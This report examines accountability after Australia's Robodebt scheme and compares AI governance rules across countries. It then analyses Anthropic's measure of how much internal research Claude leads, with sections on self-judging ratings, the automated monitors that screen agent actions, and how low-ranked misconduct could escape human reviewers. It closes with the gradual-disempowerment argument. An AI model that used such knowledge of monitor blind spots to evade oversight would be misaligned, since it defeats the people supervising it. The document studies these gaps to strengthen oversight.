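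The tribunal's rulings had little effect partly because it did not publish decisions at that level, so DHS could lose repeatedly without later claimants knowing.

### What three inquiries found about individuals

The Royal Commission publicly criticized ministers as well as officials. According to the Goulburn Post, it found that Alan Tudge, the minister for DHS, had used the media to discourage criticism, and that Christian Porter, the minister for DSS, should at least have asked to see his department's legal advice. The Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter. Six of them went to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, and its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) made the findings behind those six public.

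A separate inquiry under the Australian Public Service Commission examined whether officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. In September 2024 it found 97 breaches by 12 people. It named only the two former secretaries (department heads), Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon.

| Person and role | Royal Commission, 2023 | Code of conduct inquiry, 2024 | Anti-corruption inquiry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
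| Mark Withnell, general manager at DHS | Helped word a proposal that he knew left out averaging and the legal problem | No names published below secretary | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, senior official at DSS | Misled the Ombudsman | As above | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official at DSS | Misled the Ombudsman | As above | No corrupt conduct |
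| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at DHS | Withheld legal advice, then overstated the case for averaging | As above | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary of DHS | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet | 12 breaches; the claim that she misled Cabinet not substantiated | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Either knew the proposal was misleading or avoided asking, as a possibility to investigate | Not covered, as a politician | No corrupt conduct |
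| Renée Leon, later secretary of DHS | Not among the six | 13 breaches, including misrepresenting the legal position to the Ombudsman | Not among the six |

The inquiries disagree about several people, most obviously Campbell, partly because they had different evidence. The anti-corruption inquiry held 35 days of private hearings and questioned 33 witnesses besides the six. The inquiries also asked different questions. A secretary breaches the code if she fails to take due care, even if she is not corrupt, and the 2024 inquiry found that Campbell had failed to make sure anyone sought legal advice in 2017, when the criticism was public. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption inquiry blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realize that the advice was misleading.

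The consequences were light and slow. Four people who had breached the code were still in the public service. The recommended sanctions for them were reprimands, fines and demotions, but one retired before receiving a penalty. Former staff could not be sanctioned, though for five years they must disclose the finding if asked when they seek government work. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to secure the legal basis for the inquiry into the former secretaries.

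The corruption findings took longer. The watchdog decided in April 2024 not to investigate. It reversed that decision after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and it reported in March 2026, eleven years after the Cabinet decision. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because some of their most important admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

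Some gaps in the evidence may never be filled. The consultancy PwC had nearly completed a critical report on the scheme in 2017, which DHS paid for but never received. The Royal Commission believed that Campbell had told PwC not to deliver it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, but none of the eight documents PwC produced contained one. In its statement on the code inquiry, the Australian Public Service Commission criticized messages such as "we need to discuss" when officials use them so that they can later deny knowing something.

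### Three rules that name an official

Throughout Robodebt, each department involved had a secretary who was legally accountable for it, and each secretary had a minister. A rule requiring another responsible official would not have changed much unless that official could also see the problem and stop the system.

Australia's current rule is the second version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which took effect on 15 December 2025. Canada's Treasury Board has had a *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since 2019. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025.

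| | Australia | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | An accountable official for each agency and an owner for each significant use of AI | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, unless the department's head names someone else | A chief AI officer for each agency |
| For what | The official carries out the policy; the owner assesses and monitors the system | Impact assessment, testing, notice to the public, legal consultation | Promoting AI, overseeing compliance and deciding on waivers |
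| Power to stop a system | None spelled out for either | The department's head must approve high-impact systems, and the Treasury Board those with very high impact | The officer can refuse a waiver; the agency must stop a high-impact use if it cannot control the risks |
| Sanction | None of its own; the ordinary code of conduct applies | Treasury Board measures against departments or individuals | None specified for the officer |
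| Does it cover Robodebt? | Probably not | Yes | No |

None of them exposes the named official to a personal fine from an outside regulator, which a British senior manager can face.

### Robodebt under the Australian policy

The policy applies only to AI systems that meet at least one of several criteria. Robodebt would have met most of the criteria, since it used personal data, could seriously harm people and affected the public without human review. But the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* adopts an international definition, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Software programmed to divide a total by 26 does not do this. A cautious agency might apply the policy anyway, but in 2015 DHS was in a hurry and wanted fewer checks.

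If the department had accepted that the policy applied, it would have had to finish an impact assessment before launch and register an owner. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, the owner can come from the business side and should have, or be able to get, the skills to spot risks. For a scheme to recover overpayments, a natural choice would have been Withnell, the general manager for business integrity. One of the scheme's main proponents would then have had to assess it, and the watchdog later found that he had misled another department about it.

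A high-risk rating would have involved a board or senior executive and required a review at least once a year and an email to the Digital Transformation Agency. Under the standard, this notice is "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case". The Digital Transformation Agency would have learned of Robodebt but had no stated power to block it. The first annual review might also have come too late, because the harm was widely reported within four months of the full launch.

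The register would still have helped an investigator. It lists each system's purpose, risk rating, owner and date of assessment, and agencies must share it every six months. But it has no field for legal advice, the document that mattered most in this case.

Australia also separates the job of checking AI from the job of promoting it, at least on paper, whereas in the US one person does both. According to a statement on the ANU Cybernetics site, the accountable official at Australia's agriculture department is the chief information and security officer, while the official who used to hold that role is now chief AI officer and promotes adoption.

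### Robodebt under the Canadian and US rules

Canada's directive is the only one of the three that clearly covers Robodebt. It applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision, and expressly includes systems based on fixed rules. The department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. At the top two, a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires the department to publish the assessment, consult its lawyers from the start, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result.

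Robodebt as designed would have been impossible at level three, because an officer would have had to decide each debt, which would have eliminated most of the savings. But the department completes the questionnaire itself. Level two, which allows software to decide alone, is for moderate effects that are likely to be reversible and short-lived. An official under pressure could have argued that a wrong debt is reversible because the government can refund it.

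The duty to consult lawyers would not have been enough either, since lawyers gave the right answer in 2014 and officials worked around it. Publication might have made more difference. If welfare groups had been able to read in 2015 that the software would spread annual income evenly over fortnights, they could have objected before the first letter went out. On balance, Canada's rule would have had a fair chance of catching the scheme if officials had described it honestly.

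The US memorandum would not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. If it had applied, Robodebt would have counted as high-impact, because its output was the main basis for decisions with legal effects. The agency would then have had to test the system before launch, assess its impact, train people to oversee it and provide a way to appeal. The chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the White House budget office and publish a summary. The department expected Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, which might have tempted it to ask for a waiver.

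The Australian and US definitions create an odd incentive, because an agency that used a language model to read payslips and estimate fortnightly income would come under the rules, while one that used a cruder, less accurate formula might not.

### Audits of compliance

The newest Australian requirements are too recent to judge. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to name an owner for each use of AI that the policy covers, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with systems they already had, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. Earlier audits tested older or internal rules and found large gaps.

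In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office judged AI governance only partly effective at the tax office, whose data had been used in Robodebt. Nearly three-quarters of the AI models in use there had no completed data ethics assessment, although the tax office's own rules required one.

In Canada, the researcher Joanna Redden and her colleagues published a register in 2024 of about 300 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tested. By then, the government had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Some of the missing assessments were not violations, because the directive that requires them exempts older systems, as well as tools that play no part in administrative decisions. But outsiders could not tell which of the missing assessments were required.

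An agency has to know which AI systems it has before it can assign responsibility for them, and US agencies have had trouble even listing theirs. GAO, the congressional auditor, found in December 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted inventories with incomplete or inaccurate entries. That finding predates the current memorandum, which relies on similar inventories.

### Rules aimed at the missing legal advice

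Some recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the original failure more directly than any AI policy. The Commission recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go with the proposal to other agencies and to Cabinet ministers. It also recommended that a department that leaves legal advice in draft record why within three months. The first two would have shown the committee that approved Robodebt the 2014 warning, and the third would have required somebody to explain what happened to the law firm's draft in 2018. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

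These rules work whether or not the software is AI. They also depend less on one official's honesty, because a minister can see when a proposal is missing its legal advice.

The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of legislation that authorize automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. Robodebt had no express legislative authority. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) now advises officials who commission new laws that a system needs such authority if it makes an administrative decision itself.

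iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing the framework in July 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026) reported that the government was still consulting and was unlikely to support the bill.

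Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of harm from automation in welfare. The Royal Commission had a similar worry, describing a government that wanted savings, ministers who talked about welfare recipients as cheats, and public servants eager to oblige them. In that position, a named official would have needed to tell a minister that A$1.7 billion in promised savings was unlawful. The people who tried to raise doubts in 2014 were several ranks too junior to do that.

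## Anthropic's count of the work its AI leads

The Robodebt inquiries reconstructed one scheme after it had failed. A company that runs thousands of AI agents every day may also want to know how much of its work AI leads overall and how quickly that share is growing. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

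Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also gives figures on how the company supervises its agents and divides its computing power. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic argued that the public needs more information to consider such a proposal, and described its methods so that other companies could use them.

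### Six levels, from no AI to no people

Anthropic took its scale from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposed a detailed list of the tasks that make up AI research. The US government's O\*NET database lists the tasks in about 1,000 jobs, but its entries are too vague for this purpose. One entry for computer scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do. The paper lists more than sixty narrower tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it.

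Anthropic calls these ratings AL0 to AL5. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | AI's part | Fixing a fault in training software |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer finds and fixes the fault alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | She asks AI what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the job; she drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI writes large pieces under her close direction; she makes the choices and joins the pieces |
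| AL4 | Leads | She asks for a fix; AI finds the fault, then writes and tests the repair; she approves it |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI finds the fault, repairs it and puts the repair into use with little or no human involvement |

Epoch admits that the ratings are "quite subjective". The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most for Anthropic's headline figure. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the underlying worry that an AI system that leads may start making more consequential decisions, such as choosing the direction of research.

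### From Slack messages to 26 percent

Anthropic's method had five steps:

1. It sampled 20 percent of the relevant staff for each week of July 2026.
2. It drew about 15,000 tasks from their internal documents and their messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.
3. It arranged the tasks in a tree of 542 nodes, from broad categories down to narrow ones. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, 378 of the nodes were the narrowest kind.
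4. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI had contributed.
5. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the levels.

In August, none of the measured work was fully autonomous, 26 percent was at AL4, and more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. So at least 64 percent was at AL3, where a person still directs the work closely.

The list of tasks can affect the trend. It would omit a task that staff had given up by July, even if they had spent much of February on it. AI can also add work that nobody did before. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes what a company does. Suppose a team runs ten experiments a week, all led by people. AI then makes small experiments so easy to run that the team adds forty, all led by AI. The AI-led share goes from zero to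 80 percent, although people still lead the same ten experiments.

### Claude as its own judge

Claude was rating itself, which is an obvious objection to the ratings. Anthropic checked them against ratings by its staff. Claude's rating exactly matched a staff member's 59 percent of the time, while two staff members' ratings matched exactly 35 percent of the time.

This doesn't necessarily make Claude the better judge, because a rater who sticks to the middle will usually match individuals more often than they match one another. Suppose that for a typical task half the staff say AL3, a quarter say AL2 and a quarter say AL4. Two of them, picked at random, agree 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5 percent of the time. A judge that always says AL3, without looking at the task, agrees with them 50 percent of the time.

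Chance could account for much of the 59 percent too. If two raters assigned levels at random in the published proportions (64 percent at AL3, 26 percent at AL4 and the rest at a single lower level), they would agree just under half the time. Pairs of staff agreed less often than that, so staff probably spread their ratings more widely than Claude did, unless the check used an unusual mix of tasks. A headline figure based on staff ratings might have been quite different, though the agreement rates don't show in which direction.

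The direction of the disagreements at the AL3–AL4 boundary would be more informative. If staff would have moved a quarter of Claude's AL4 ratings down to AL3 and none up, the 26 percent would fall to about 20 percent. If they would have moved as many up as down, the total would barely change, however often they disagreed about individual tasks.

If Anthropic used the same judge and rules for both months, random mistakes could not explain the rise from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent. A consistent bias is harder to rule out, because agents leave long written records of what they do, whereas two researchers may settle the plan for an experiment over lunch. A judge that reads documents and messages will see more of the agents' contribution than of the researchers'. The company's interests are mixed, since a high number might impress investors and support Amodei's call for a slowdown,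 but it could also attract regulators.

Outsiders could test the judge directly. A summary on the Korean forum for the AI software library PyTorch, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), lists two requirements for verification: a method that companies share, and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. The check would take little work. An evaluator could have people and a rival's model rate a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would make this check possible.

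### How the weights change the share

Any statement that AI leads some percentage of the work is a weighted share:

**AI-led share = total weight of the AI-led tasks ÷ total weight of all tasks**

Counting every task once gives renaming a file the same weight as releasing a model. The table shows an invented week in which a team completes ten tasks. "Hours" are the hours a person would need, and the consequence points are one manager's estimate of how much depends on getting each task right.

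| Tasks | Number | Hours | Consequence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by AI: repair a test, clean a data set, draw charts | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Led by people: four routine experiments | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Led by people: choose the next project, approve a large training run, decide whether to release a model | 3 | 6 | 47 |
| **AI-led share** | **30%** | **50%** | **5%** |

All three percentages are correct. The share of tasks shows how common AI-led tasks are, and the share of hours is useful for planning how many people to hire. The share of points, 5 percent, is the most relevant to an investigator asking who runs the team, but it is also the easiest to manipulate because somebody has to assign the points. Another manager might give the data cleaning 30 points instead of 1 because a mistake there would spoil every later experiment, and the AI-led share would rise to 36 percent. An organization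 that reports a single share should therefore publish its weights, and preferably show the result under two or three sets of them.

Anthropic made a similar explicit choice in its measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. The measure gives more weight to fully automated use of Claude than to use in which Claude only assists a person, The Decoder reported. That is reasonable for studying jobs, but a different weighting would change which occupations look most exposed.

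### Who decides whether to use the fix

Even a well-weighted share of work does not measure a share of decisions. Claude could lead every task at Anthropic at AL4 and hold no decision rights, because at that level, by definition, a person supervises the work, corrects its course and approves the result. An agent may find a fault, write the repair and test it, but an engineer still decides whether to deploy it. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the agent has taken over initiation and much of the implementation, while ratification stays with the engineer.

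Whether the engineer keeps real authority depends on how much she knows about the repair when she approves it, which the index does not measure. Other data from Anthropic suggest that her attention is scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing, so they now get much of their knowledge of the work through software.

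The supervision figures in Anthropic's September post show a similar bottleneck. According to the Korean summary, automated monitors cover all agent actions on the company's systems. IT之家 reports that in August, one monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or more than 20,000. Another reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer.

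It would be unreasonable to ask people to read all 100,000 conversations, but the monitor that ranks them has considerable power over which ones people see, like the software that orders applicants for a recruiter. If it ranked some kind of misconduct low, the reviewers would probably never learn of it from their 50 cases. Anthropic could check for this by having them also read a random sample of conversations that the monitor ranked low or did not flag.

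AI can also influence decisions in tasks that the index places below AL4. A researcher who directs every step of an experiment may have taken the idea for it from Claude. Anthropic has compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's score as 51 percent in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This test comes closer to measuring decisions than the 26 percent figure does, but nobody had to act on the answers. To learn how much authority has moved to AI, Anthropic would need to record how often researchers follow Claude's suggestions when they would otherwise have done something else.

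### Measures that come closer to decisions

Six months before Anthropic's post, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research. The metrics are meant to track how far automation has gone and the size of the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. More automation can narrow the gap, because agents' detailed logs make their work easier to audit, or widen it, because people who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to find mistakes in it.

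Several of their metrics address decisions more directly than a share of work does. The last column of the table adds some limits.

| Metric | What a company would record | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | A survey after each major decision, such as setting research priorities, starting a training run or releasing a model | Influence that the people deciding did not notice |
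| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take without approval, and which need a person's review | Approvals that people give without reading |
| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend on oversight, from time-tracking software | Whether they understood what they reviewed |
| Oversight retrospectives | How often AI's output turned out to have defects, by how closely people had reviewed it | Choices that were unwise but contained no defect |

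Chan and colleagues consider the first three the easiest for a company to start with, and they stress that the metrics work best in combination. If AI's part in major decisions grew while more of its output proved defective, a company would have good reason to worry. Permission lists may give an investigator the most information for the effort, because they are short and an outsider can check them against the software's actual settings. If a list once required approval for starting a large training run and no longer does, the change would be a dated record of a decision right changing hands.

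The survey is the only one of the four that could produce a share of decisions. Suppose a company made 40 major decisions in a year, and in 30 of them people chose an option that AI supplied. AI's share would be 75 percent if the company counted all 30, but it might be 10 percent if the company counted only decisions that would have gone differently without AI. The second definition is more meaningful, but people are bad at judging what they would otherwise have done. For at least some decisions, the company could ask them to write down their preferred option before they see AI's.

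### Other companies' figures, and a different measure

The figure that AI companies publish most often is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues quote Alphabet, Google's parent company, as saying in early 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Later that year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged. The companies may define AI-written code differently, and Google's engineers maintain many products that have nothing to do with AI research, so we can't conclude from these figures that Anthropic had automated its research much further than Google. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, but that is a forecast and can't be compared with either figure.

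Anthropic attributed more than 80 percent of its code to Claude at a time when, according to its later index, Claude led well under 80 percent of its research work. Using the code figure to estimate how much of the research Claude led would have greatly overstated Claude's role.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the speed of progress instead. Its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged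 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

This speed-up is only loosely related to the 26 percent. If Claude led 26 percent of the work, measured by time, and did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, the research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. If the true speed-up is nearer 2, much of the gain must have come from work at AL3, where people direct Claude closely. AI can therefore speed up a company's work a great deal before it leads most of that work.

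METR is a more independent source than Anthropic's index, but it is not fully independent. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but that AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic could also redact METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence might help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the support for them.

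Even so, the access led to a disagreement that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Most companies do not face such a check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

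Some readers have already used the index to make forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast could be right, since an increase from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is very fast and METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead. But the remaining tasks may be harder than the ones Claude already leads, and Claude could lead nearly all tasks while people kept the few decisions with the most consequence points.

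### Estimates of AI-written text

Most organizations publish neither an index nor their internal records, so researchers have looked for traces of AI in the text these organizations do release. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of AI-assisted text in whole collections of documents rather than trying to identify individual AI-written documents, which is much less reliable.

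Their method relies on the fact that language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose a certain word appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences that people write and in 11 of every 1,000 that AI writes. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in this year's press releases, then:

**AI share = (3 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1) = 20%**

The researchers did this with many words at once. By late 2024, they attributed to AI up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases, about 18 percent in consumers' complaints about financial companies, about 14 percent in United Nations press releases and just under 10 percent in small firms' job advertisements. These figures are two years old, and the current shares are probably higher. The estimates become less reliable as the models' style changes and as people pick up words that models use often.

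In an earlier study of its customers, Anthropic found that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. The figure covers only companies' use of one vendor's product, so it doesn't show how much of their total work AI did.

The share of text that AI writes is a poor measure of its authority, as is the percentage of an AI draft that survives in a police report. An AI-written press release may announce a merger that the directors agreed on months earlier, while a two-line email that an executive typed herself may pass on an AI system's recommendation to close a factory.

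### The argument that gives these shares their interest

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Its premise is that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers. This dependence gives people influence even where their formal rights are weak, because they can strike, resign or refuse an order.

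If AI takes over that work, institutions will need people's cooperation less. Competition makes it hard to hold back, since a company that insists on human labour may lose to one that doesn't. Losses in one area can also spread to others. For example, companies that earn their profits with few workers could use the money to lobby for favourable laws, and a government that taxes those companies would depend less on its citizens' wages. Each handover might be sensible for those who make it. On this argument, a rising share of AI-led work could be an early sign of trouble even while people still sign every decision.

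Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in response to the paper that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make AI systems do what their users intend. People with such systems could ask them where current trends lead, have them bargain and campaign on their behalf, and act before losing much. On this view, handing work to AI is like hiring a good lawyer, which usually gives the client more influence. Greenblatt worried more about a small group of people using AI to take power from everyone else.

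The reply is strong against the idea that people would gradually become powerless without noticing. It is weaker on competition, because a company may know where a trend leads and still be unable to stop alone. It also depends on ordinary people having AI systems comparable to those of the companies and governments they deal with.

The two sides disagree about whether people could take the work back, or refuse its results and have that refusal count. A figure like Anthropic's 26 percent can't settle this, because the share of AI-led work would rise whichever side is right. An organization could run a small test by withdrawing its agents from one process for a week and recording whether staff can still do the work, how long it takes, and which decisions differ.
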